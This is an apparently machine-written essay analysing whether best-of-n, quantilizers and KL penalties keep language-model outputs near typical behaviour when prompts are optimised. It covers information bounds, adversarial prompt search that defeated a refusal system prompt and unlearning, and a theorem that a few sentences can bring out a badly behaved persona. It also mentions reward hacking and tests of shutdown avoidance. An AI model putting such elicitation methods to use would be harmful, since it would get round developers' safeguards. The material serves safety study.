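# Searching over prompts and contexts, and whether a language model's outputs stay anchored to typical behaviour

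## What is the anchoring argument, and where does the context enter it?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given text. To get an answer, software draws a continuation at random according to those probabilities. Developers often draw several continuations, score each one and keep the best.

One argument for the safety of this procedure, the anchoring argument, is that the model wrote every output, and a modest number of samples will seldom include anything it would hardly ever write. Outputs picked from these samples should therefore stay near the model's typical behaviour, even when the scoring is poor. The probability theory behind this argument is simple and correct.

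What counts as typical depends on the context, meaning all the text a model receives before it produces its output. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), worked examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. A model's typical outputs are different when a user asks for a recipe than when a user asks for the next page of a thriller. People no longer write every context by hand. Programs repeatedly rewrite prompts to raise a score, attackers search for wordings that get past a model's refusals, and AI agents working in many steps add the results of their own actions to their contexts.

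### Samples, selection and divergence

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Here, p(y | c) is the probability of output y given context c. For a fixed c, p(· | c) is the reference distribution, and a sample is one draw from it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is", about 950 of 1,000 samples will read "Paris". The model builds longer outputs one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so p(y | c) is the probability of the first token given c, times the probability of the second given c and the first, and so on.

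Safety questions usually concern a kind of behaviour rather than one exact string. Let S be the set of all outputs that show the behaviour, such as all outputs with usable instructions for making chlorine gas. Then p(S | c) is the sum of their probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) call this the elicitation probability of a query, and estimate it by sampling many outputs from the same query and counting how many are in S. They found that many queries had small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model refused on most attempts.

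Best-of-n, the simplest form of selection, draws n outputs independently from one context, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, so the probability of returning 1 rises from ½ with one draw to ¾ with two, and to 1 − 1/2ⁿ with n.

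KL divergence measures how far such a procedure has moved from the reference distribution. If π is the new distribution, then

KL(π ‖ p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [π(y | c) / p(y | c)].

The KL divergence of π from p is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when π gives some probability to an output that has zero probability under p. In the two-output example with two draws, it is 0.13 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

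### The argument in its strongest form

For best-of-n to return an output in S, at least one of the n draws has to land in S. The probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single draw does. So

P(best-of-n returns an output in S | c) ≤ n · p(S | c).

Selection multiplies a behaviour's probability by an amplification factor of at most n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the same bound for the ratio of the probability density after selection to the density before it.

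The argument is strong because its proof doesn't depend on the scoring function. The factor is still n even if the scoring function is careless or written by an adversary. A search over all possible texts for the one with the highest score can return a text to which the model gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, whereas best-of-100 will almost never return such a text.

The anchoring argument assumes that, in an ordinary context, the model produces harmful outputs with some very small probability ε, and that the number of draws n is much smaller than 1/ε. It follows that the selected output is harmful with probability at most nε, whatever the objective. The first assumption is hard to establish. A tester who draws 1,000 outputs and sees nothing harmful can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that ε is below about 0.003. For best-of-100, that gives a bound of 0.3, which is too high to be reassuring.

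The drift is also slow when measured by KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. This bound is 3.6 nats for 100 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

An output can stay near the reference distribution and still be bad, and the anchor to that distribution weakens as n grows. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems with an imperfect reward model, a second network that scores answers. As n increased, accuracy first rose above that of the unselected model and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. More draws reach rarer outputs, which the reward model more often scores wrongly. Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in quality contains a term that grows with the square root of n. The fall in accuracy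 is an example of reward hacking that occurs without any change of context. In reward hacking, an output scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016), a design for an agent that optimises only up to a point, applies the same idea in a more general setting. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates it formally. A quantilizer starts with a distribution D over actions that one has reason to trust, such as the actions human demonstrators take. It ranks the actions by the score it has been given, then samples from D restricted to the top fraction q. The restriction keeps only a fraction q of the probability and scales it up by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

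Suppose every action does some amount of hidden harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. The expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so if no probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, neither has the expected harm. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's result, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose score ignores whether it crashes the market. If the trusted distribution seldom leads to crashes, sampling from its top 10% raises the expected harm by a factor of ten at most, and sampling from its top 1% by a factor of a hundred at most. Taylor also showed that one cannot do better in the worst case, because any strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times likelier is exposed to a hidden harm that only that action causes.

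Carey shows that no quantilizer with q below 1 has a guarantee if hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. In that case, D may be acceptable on average only because the two cancel, and selection could discard the good ones. In Carey's experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, agents trained to maximise a flawed score did badly on the true one, and quantilizers beat them every time. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one of the three tasks, a hopping robot. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The reason is that the factor multiplies across decisions, so tenfold amplification at each of six decisions allows a millionfold amplification of the whole sequence.

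The third device is a KL penalty, which developers use in reinforcement learning, where they reward a model's outputs and adjust its weights. Training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base model. As Beirami and colleagues recall, the best distribution for that objective is found by multiplying each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescaling. If rewards run from 0 to R, no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the base model. When β = R/10, that limit is about 22,000.

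*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why KL divergence suits this purpose better than other measures of distance. The base policy is the distribution over actions that one wants to stay near. The KL penalty is large if a new policy gives even a modest probability to an output that the base policy almost rules out, and infinite if it gives any probability to an output that the base policy makes impossible. Total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, has neither property.

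Still, a KL limit is weaker than a limit on the amplification factor, because KL divergence is an average. Best-of-100 stays within 3.6 nats of the reference and cannot raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour above 1 in 10,000, but another distribution at the same KL divergence can give that behaviour a probability of about 0.3. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the errors in a reward function are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively likely, some policies under a KL penalty earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, so the result is more a warning about future reward functions than a finding about those models.

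### What the bounds leave open

Each of these guarantees compares two distributions under the same context. The probability of S under best-of-n is at most n times p(S | c), the quantilizer's cost is at most 1/q times the cost under D, and the KL penalty measures departures from the base model's behaviour given the same preceding text. The bound of Beirami and colleagues holds for every prompt, including prompts that someone has searched for, but the reference distribution on the right-hand side changes with the prompt. They also prove a version averaged over many prompts, in which the same collection of prompts appears on both sides.

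One can split the total amplification, measured from an ordinary context c₀, into two factors:

P(selected output in S | c) / p(S | c₀) = [P(selected output in S | c) / p(S | c)] × [p(S | c) / p(S | c₀)].

The anchoring argument limits the first bracket to n but doesn't limit the second, which is the effect of replacing c₀ with c.

If a behaviour has probability one in a million in context A, best-of-100 returns it with probability at most one in 10,000, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. If the behaviour has probability 0.05 in context B, the bound becomes 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The chance that 100 samples from B include the behaviour is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994, and a scorer that favours the behaviour will pick it whenever it appears. The change of context and selection together make the behaviour almost a million times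 more likely, with the change of context contributing a factor of 50,000 and selection a factor of about 20.

A 5% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once takes about 51,000 draws in context A, but only one in context B. Someone who limits the number of draws but ignores the choice between A and B has limited the smaller of the two effects.

Nothing so far shows that contexts like B exist for a given behaviour, or that anyone can find them. But ordinary variation in prompts already changes these probabilities. Jones and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities. Under these prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and recorded the probability of that option. Using 100 to 1,000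 prompts, they could forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands with an average error of 0.05. So the worst case over contexts grows fairly regularly with the number of contexts, even though nobody was optimising the prompts here. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

People who considered quantilizers for language models noticed the dependence on context, since a prompt is the obvious way to get a trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an online forum, proposes a prompt in which a good person describes how to carry out a task. Samples from that context should look like the plans of a good person, though perhaps not a very able one. The post then changes the prompt to make the person extremely capable as well, and concedes that this raises the odds of both good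 and bad outcomes. The few added words replace the trusted distribution with a different one, and the 1/q guarantee applies equally to the new distribution.

### Four ways to choose a context

How much the second bracket matters depends on who or what chooses c, and for what purpose.

In the mildest case, a developer writes a system prompt by hand, tries a few wordings in ordinary prose and reads the results. The anchoring argument fits this case best because the developer can sample from the context that users will get and measure p(S | c) there, at least down to the rates that a test of that size can detect.

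A prompt optimiser is a program that automates the drafting of prompts. It rewrites instructions, runs the model with each version and keeps the versions that score well on some task, while the model's weights stay fixed. If outputs of some unwanted kind happen to score well, the search will favour contexts in which they are common, even if nobody running it wants atypical behaviour. The same flawed score may then also be used to choose among the samples.

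An adversary starts with an unwanted output and searches for a context that maximises its probability, p(S | c). The anchoring argument holds only if this probability is small. Jones and colleagues point out that such optimisation can find cases too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss behaviours when it works on the wrong part of the input. An adversary's success is therefore evidence about which outputs a context can make likely, but only weak evidence about how often ordinary users will see them.

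No one chooses an agent's whole context, because it builds up as the agent acts. Cohen and colleagues model an agent's life as one long sequence of actions and observations, in which each action depends on everything before it. The opening instructions may be ordinary, but after a hundred steps most of the context consists of the model's own earlier outputs and the responses from tools, websites and other people. Selecting among early actions therefore also selects later contexts, and Cohen and colleagues argue that even a KL penalty can stop constraining the agent effectively once this history becomes novel.

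A deployed system may combine all of these. For example, an agent may follow a developer's instructions that an optimiser has reworked, while reading a web page that an attacker has planted. One could try to restore the bound by treating the context as a draw from a trusted distribution and limiting the selection there too, but a search that can pick any text has no such limit. Does the anchoring argument then fail entirely when the input is optimised, or does something else, such as the length of the context, the difficulty of the search or a restriction to ordinary-looking text, still keep the outputs near what the model would usually produce?

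## How much information must a context carry to make an atypical output typical?

If an output is rare on average over the contexts a model would itself write, Bayes' rule implies that any context that makes the output common must also be rare. This limit does little to keep outputs near typical behaviour, because even an ordinary sentence is rare enough to satisfy it.

### An identity and a bound

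Suppose a model writes the context as well as the output. It produces a context c with probability p(c), and then an output y with probability p(y | c). Averaged over contexts, the probability of y is

p(y) = the sum, over all contexts c, of p(c) · p(y | c).

The probability of producing both c and y is p(c) · p(y | c). It is also p(y) · p(c | y), where p(c | y) is the probability that the context was c, given that the output was y. Setting these equal and dividing by p(y) · p(c) gives

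p(y | c) / p(y) = p(c | y) / p(c) ≤ 1 / p(c).

The inequality holds because p(c | y) is a probability and can't exceed 1. The ratio on the left is the context's amplification factor, but here the baseline is an average over contexts instead of one ordinary context. The same derivation works if a set of outputs S replaces y.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the same identity to study memorisation, the storing of training text in a model's weights. They estimate p(y) by averaging over passages sampled from the training data. The ratio of p(y | c) to p(y) measures the context's effect, which p(y | c) alone does not. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but it also gives that name a fair probability after many other openings, so the ratio is small and the high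 probability isn't evidence that the model memorised the sentence. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion would label memorised were common text of this kind.

If an output has an average probability of 10⁻¹², a context that raises it to 0.5 amplifies it by a factor of 5 × 10¹¹, so p(c) can be at most 2 × 10⁻¹². The context must therefore carry at least about 39 bits of surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a text's probability.

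The same bound holds for many contexts combined. Let C be the set of all contexts that give y a probability of at least 0.5. Then p(y) is at least 0.5 · p(C), so p(C) is at most 2 × 10⁻¹². Someone drawing contexts at random from the model would need about 5 × 10¹¹ draws or more, on average, to find one in C.

### Why an ordinary sentence is improbable enough

Probabilities multiply along a sentence, so surprisals add. At about 3 bits a token, a reasonable figure for prose under a good model, it takes only 13 tokens to carry 39 bits. A 30-token sentence carries 90 bits and has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so the bound allows it to make an output up to 10²⁷ times more likely.

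Such a sentence needn't look odd. A token chosen from eight equally likely continuations has a surprisal of three bits, and thirty such choices make a sentence that probably no one has written before but that no reader would find strange. Gibberish needs fewer tokens. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so three are enough.

Taking logarithms of the identity shows how the bits divide:

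surprisal of c = log₂ [p(y | c) / p(y)] + surprisal of c given y.

If a 90-bit sentence raises the probability of y from 10⁻¹² to 0.5, then 39 of its bits bear on y, and the other 51 are unrelated choices of wording and detail. Most 90-bit sentences have no bits that bear on y. A 90-bit remark about the weather is just as improbable as a 90-bit sentence that makes y likely, so the total surprisal of a context can't distinguish them. A cap on surprisal that excluded every context that could produce this amplification would have to be below 39 bits. That would rule out most prompts longer than a dozen tokens, and system prompts often have hundreds or thousands.

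The bound is stronger when the target is one exact long text. A new text of 1,000 tokens, at 3 bits each, has a surprisal of about 3,000 bits. A 90-bit prompt can remove at most 90 bits, or 0.09 bits a token. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for transformers, the design behind most current language models. The difference a prompt makes to the average surprisal per token of a fixed answer becomes negligible when the answer is long enough and the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's. The prompt may strongly affect the start of the answer, but its influence on later tokens fades.

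For a kind of behaviour, though, the information needed depends on the combined probability of the whole set S. If that probability is 10⁻¹², 39 bits may be enough, whether the outputs are fifty tokens long or five thousand.

It can also be difficult to get an accurate p(c) from a chat model. Developers first train a language model to predict all kinds of text, then usually train it further on conversations, where commonly only the assistant's replies count towards the training objective. A model trained this way can still assign a probability to a user's message, but only the first stage trained it to do so accurately. That probability may be far from how often users write such a message, which would also make p(y) inaccurate, because p(y) averages over contexts.

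The derivation also works if p(c) is replaced by any other distribution μ over contexts, such as one fitted to real requests. The baseline is then the average of p(y | c) over μ, and the bound becomes 1/μ(c). "Typical" then means typical for a stated population of contexts, which is arguably what a developer wants to know. If μ gives a context zero probability, the bound is infinite, so an output's rarity under μ doesn't limit its probability in that context.

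### Sampling contexts as well as outputs

A useful guarantee does survive if someone samples the contexts instead of building them. Draw N contexts from a trusted distribution μ, draw n outputs from each, and let any procedure at all choose one of the resulting N · n pairs. Let A be any set of context-output pairs to avoid. Pairs are the right unit, because a list of toxic doses is harmless in a reply to a pharmacist's question and harmful in a reply to someone planning a murder. If a single random pair falls in A with probability P(A), then

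P(the chosen pair is in A) ≤ N · n · P(A).

The proof is the same as for best-of-n, with pairs in place of outputs. Outputs that share a context aren't independent, but the proof only adds up probabilities, which doesn't require independence.

With 1,000 contexts and 100 outputs from each, the factor is 100,000. A behaviour with an average probability of 10⁻¹² then has a probability below 10⁻⁷, even if the procedure picks the worst of those contexts. The 100,000 system prompts that Jones and colleagues had a model write were drawn this way, because no score guided the writing.

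The bound no longer holds once an optimiser constructs the context. Suppose it builds a 20-token prompt one position at a time. At each position it draws 100 candidate tokens from the model, scores the outputs that each one leads to, and keeps the best, so it scores 2,000 candidates in all. Picking the best of 2,000 complete prompts, drawn independently, could make a given kind of prompt at most 2,000 times more likely. But selecting at each position allows a factor of up to 100 each time, and the factors multiply, as they do in any selection over many rounds. The search could therefore make a given kind of prompt up to 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times more likely than in a random draw.

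A bound on an adaptive search should therefore count the information that the scores return rather than the number of trials. If each of B trials returns only pass or fail, there are 2ᴮ possible records of results, and the search is at most 2ᴮ times as likely to end in a given set of contexts as it would be if it were given the best fixed record regardless of the actual results. So 39 pass-or-fail answers could in principle supply the 39 bits in the example, much as twenty yes-or-no questions can pick one object out of a million.

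Real searches are far less efficient. If the behaviour is almost impossible in every context the searcher tries, every trial fails and the searcher learns almost nothing. A graded score removes this obstacle, because a searcher who can read the model's probabilities can see that one wording has raised the target's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, keep that wording, and continue from there.

The difficulty of searching for prompts may not protect a model from attackers. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of limited length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. But their proof encodes logic puzzles in a transformer built for the purpose, so it concerns the hardest cases and not the trained models that people use. An attacker also has an easier task, because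 they only need a prompt that works and don't have to find the best one or prove that none exists.

### Counting what short prompts can reach

Prompt length also limits how many outputs a model can produce, and this limit doesn't depend on the probabilities of contexts. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token at each step, so each prompt has exactly one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens and Vᵐ strings of m tokens. The prompts can therefore produce at most Vᵏ of the strings, a share of 1/Vᵐ⁻ᵏ. For a vocabulary of 50,000, ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of all twenty-token strings.

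Random sampling hardly changes this. Because probabilities sum to 1, a single prompt can give at most 1/q outputs a probability of q or more. At most 100 · Vᵏ strings can therefore have a probability of at least 1% under some k-token prompt, which is fewer than one extra prompt token would allow. Yu and colleagues publish a version of this argument. If prompts are limited to a fixed fraction of the answer's length, for any fraction a little below 1, then for every answer length beyond a certain point there is an answer that no such prompt can make sufficiently probable.

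The argument shows that most strings are unreachable, but not which ones. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. If prose carries 3 bits of information per token, there are roughly 2⁶⁰ plausible twenty-token passages, about the same as the number of four-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000. So counting alone can't rule out a model in which every such passage can be reached with a four-token prompt.

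A prompt somewhat longer than the target can produce nearly any text simply by including it and asking the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, with 50-token openings of Wikipedia entries. The model exactly reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from entries written after training. Whether the text was in the training data made no difference, because the prompt contained all of it.

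Between these extremes, researchers have measured how much text a model can reproduce from a very short input. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights fixed and optimised such a vector directly, instead of choosing tokens, until the model generated a chosen text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

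Surprisal, not length, limited the passages. Kuratov and colleagues compared a model's surprisal at the same text with and without the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,870 bits on old books, 4,770 on fan fiction published after the model's release, and 4,540 on strings of random words, although the longest random text was only half as long as the others. The vector supplied roughly the same amount of information each time, and the model's knowledge of English supplied the rest. The new fan fiction did as well as the old books, which suggests that the model wasn't drawing on memorised copies. Over 1,568 tokens, 4,870 bits is about 3.1 bits a token, close to the rate assumed above.

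Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, explain the pattern in these results with a counting argument for input vectors. A computer stores numbers to finite precision, so k vectors can take only finitely many distinguishable values and can produce only finitely many outputs. The length of text that is reliably reachable therefore grows at most in proportion to k, and beyond this length the reachable share of strings falls exponentially. In tests with one to five vectors on several families of small models, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and passages from books were reachable at greater lengths than random strings. The theoretical limit was at first several times the measured length, and about twenty times for one model,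 but refinements brought it closer.

A user who can only type can put much less information into each input position than one who can supply vectors directly. A token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 32,768. Models use little of that capacity. For example, Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors are that size, recovered about 2,100 bits from one, or 6% of the maximum.

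### The search for the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the comparison of lengths into a test of memorisation. Common definitions, which Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) survey in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, require only that some prompt makes the model output the training text, and place no limit on the prompt's length. A request to repeat a text would then make everything count as memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead define the adversarial compression ratio:

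ratio = number of tokens in the target / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding.

They count a training text as memorised if the ratio exceeds 1, reasoning that when a model returns more text than it was given, the excess must have come from its weights.

There are too many prompts to try them all, so the length of the shortest one has to be estimated by searching. The search starts from five random tokens and uses the gradient of the target's surprisal to pick candidate replacements. It tries a batch of these, keeps the best, and repeats for up to 200 steps. If the model then outputs the target exactly, the search starts again with one token fewer. If not, it starts again with five more tokens and a higher step limit. The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, since the search may have missed a shorter one. The true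 ratio can therefore be higher than the measured one.

The main experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. On Pythia-1.4B, 47% of a set of famous quotations had a shorter prompt, and the average ratio was 1.17. When ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the share fell to 11% and the average ratio to 0.68, so the test mostly detects exact wording. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also passed, typically ones that appear in many places on the internet. More of the quotations passed on larger models.

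For two other kinds of text, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target. The first was 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and the second was sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. The search could still elicit any such output if it was allowed a long enough prompt.

The failure to find shorter prompts for the news sentences is more informative than the failure for random strings. The counting argument already made the random-string result almost certain. At most about one string in V has any shorter prompt, so with a vocabulary of around 50,000 the chance that any of the 100 strings had one was no more than about 0.2%. The same argument doesn't predict failure for the news sentences, because there are enough short prompts to cover all ordinary prose several times over. That failure therefore reflects something about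 these models or about the search. A second search method, which used random replacements and no gradients, gave the same pattern. An optimised token appears to deliver far fewer than the 15 or so bits it could in principle carry.

Cooper and colleagues have since weakened the claim about new text. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt elicited the 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. A 14-token prompt elicited Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing every shot you don't take, a ratio of 1.21, but that line was very probably in the training data.

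The new result has two qualifications. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the test for success, requiring only that the target's tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of at least 0.9. For a 23-token sentence, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole sentence. The optimised prompt also contained several of the sentence's own words, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". In a milder case from the original paper, the four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" includes "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest penalising a prompt for every target token it reuses, which might push the Brunson sentence back below 1 but would not affect the Gretzky line.

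They relaxed the test because they found a fault in the released code. In 16 runs, 11 prompts that the code marked as successful failed to reproduce the target when the model generated text normally. They don't know whether this affected the published figures. The broad contrast between famous quotations and new text probably still holds, but a ratio only slightly above 1 is weak evidence that a text is stored in the weights.

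### From the weights or from the prompt?

A ratio of lengths only roughly measures the information in bits. The information that a prompt supplies about an output is the output's surprisal without the prompt minus its surprisal with the prompt. The model supplies whatever else is needed to produce the output. A few tokens can be enough to elicit a memorised quotation, because the prompt may only need to distinguish it from other texts that the model knows. An unfamiliar sentence needs a prompt that specifies its content. A model can also compute some outputs. As Schwarzschild and colleagues note, a request to count from 1 to 1,000 gives a very high ratio, although the model needn't have stored that sequence.

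The distinction matters in practice for unlearning, where developers try to remove some knowledge from a model after training. If a prompt found by search makes the model output that knowledge, either the removal failed or the prompt supplied it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) adds that good scores on ordinary questions don't show whether a strategic prompt can recover the information.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found several signs that attempts to remove information from models had failed. A system prompt that told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations made it refuse a plain request for one. With that system prompt in place, a new search still found a short string of tokens that made the model give the quotation when added to the request. The string was about as long as the one needed without the system prompt. After sixteen steps of unlearning, a model trained to forget answers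 about fictitious authors could not complete any of the answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers themselves could still elicit a considerable share of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues also attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using prompts optimised only to get an affirmative reply. These elicited 57% of the relevant responses before unlearning and 50% after it. Since the prompts were built without any information about the correct answers, the answers must have come from the weights.

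Some attacks are harder to interpret. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has three of the same authors, examines an earlier attack on a model that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. The attack placed the same optimised 100-token prompt before every question and reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option multiple-choice questions. Specifying the answers to 55% of the questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, at two bits per answer. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The prompt was therefore large enough to contain the answers, so the attack doesn't prove that the model still knew them.

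The prompt had room for the answers, but that doesn't show it contained them. The search that produced it used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Any other answers could only have come from the models the search consulted, one of which was the original model before unlearning. To show that a prompt can bring in knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, optimised a prompt on that model with seven questions, and gave the prompt to a copy that hadn't been trained on them. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Answers could have entered the prompt through the overfitted model, but the prompt may also have helped the copy use what it already knew, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

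Feng and colleagues recommend that tests of unlearning inject as little information as possible. Another remedy is to test for facts that the attacker never had. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the supposedly removed facts and measured how well the model recovered others that couldn't be guessed from them. Further training on the known facts restored 88% of the model's accuracy on the others before unlearning, so most of that information was still in the weights. The method requires the two groups of facts to be independent, which is hard to arrange. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on questions about some invented authors, it also improved on questions about different invented authors, whom it could have known nothing about.

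The risk from an atypical output depends on whether its content comes from the prompt or the weights. If the content has to come from the prompt, whoever wrote the prompt already had it, and the model adds little beyond the wording. If the content is already in the weights but the model hardly ever produces it, anchoring to typical behaviour gives much less protection, because the context needs only enough bits to select that output.

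Cooper and colleagues show that a model can memorise much more of a book than sampling is likely to reproduce. They measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each 50-token passage of a book, given the 50 tokens before it, and compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author that the model can't have been trained on. By this standard the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 samples per passage would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the remaining passages have probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so sampling one of them at a thousand attempts a second would take longer than the age of the universe.

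The gap looks much smaller in bits. A probability of 10⁻²¹ is a surprisal of 70 bits, about as much as two dozen tokens of ordinary prose carry. Some contexts close part of such a gap. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that lengthening the quoted opening of a memorised passage from 32 to 128 tokens made the continuation more probable in all three models tested, and that adding documents before the opening made less difference when the opening was longer. A longer quotation is an easy way to supply the right bits, but it works only for someone who has the text. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a short instruction in plain language could supply the bits needed to make a kind of behaviour typical.

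## Why can a few sentences change what a model is likely to say?

A few plain sentences can be enough to elicit a behaviour when the model has already learned to imitate the kind of writer who behaves that way, because the sentences only have to indicate which kind of writer to imitate.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by judges, teenagers, textbook authors and swindlers. A judge and a teenager finish the same half-sentence differently, so good prediction depends on telling them apart. In-context learning is the name for changes in a model's behaviour that come from its context while its weights stay fixed. Many researchers describe it as inference about the source of the text. The context is evidence about who is writing, and the model continues as that source would:

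p(y | c) = the sum, over all sources z, of p(z | c) · p(y | z, c).

Here p(z | c) is the probability that the source is z, given the context c. An output that is very rare on average may be common for one source, and a context can make the output likely by raising the probability of that source. The formula describes the model's outputs and doesn't require the network to store a list of authors.

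Adding three words to a prompt can change what a model writes. GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution when the heading was "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". With "ARC Technical Report" added at the start of the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote a report presenting a supposed solution. The added words presumably changed the likely author from a writer of general articles to a research group.

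*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this view to chat assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the proposal is that later training shifts weight towards the Assistant but doesn't eliminate the other characters. If so, a context could shift weight back towards them.

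### A mixture of two sources

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculate how much text that would take. They reduce the many sources to two, a badly behaved one with distribution B and a well-behaved one with distribution G. The probability that the model gives to any whole text is then

P = a · B + (1 − a) · G.

The weights a and 1 − a apply before the model has read anything. After it has read a context s, Bayes' rule gives new ones:

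odds of B against G = [a / (1 − a)] × [B(s) / G(s)].

If the bad source is 100 times as likely as the good one to write a certain sentence, that sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by 100. A sentence that both are equally likely to write doesn't change the odds, however unusual it is.

The main theorem concerns one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness, and assumes that every sentence has a true score for it between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). It uses four quantities:

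- a is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, and has to be above zero.
- b is a lower limit on the evidence per sentence. When the bad source writes a text, each new sentence must favour B over G by more than b nats on average, however long the text already is. This average is the KL divergence between the two sources' distributions over the next sentence.
- γ is a negative number that the bad source's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt.
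- ε is a margin of error.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is

(1/b) · (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof uses a prompt made of text that the bad source, B, could generate. If n-sentence texts drawn from B favour B over the good source, G, by more than bn nats on average, at least one of them must favour B by more than bn nats. With that text as the context, G keeps a weight of at most (1/a) · e⁻ᵇⁿ. The formula gives the prompt length at which this weight is negligible.

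From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/a lies between 18 and 30, and b between 5 and 20. If log 1/a is 18, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With b = 5 and ε = 0.1, the length is then (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Other values in these ranges give lengths between 1.1 and 6.7 sentences.

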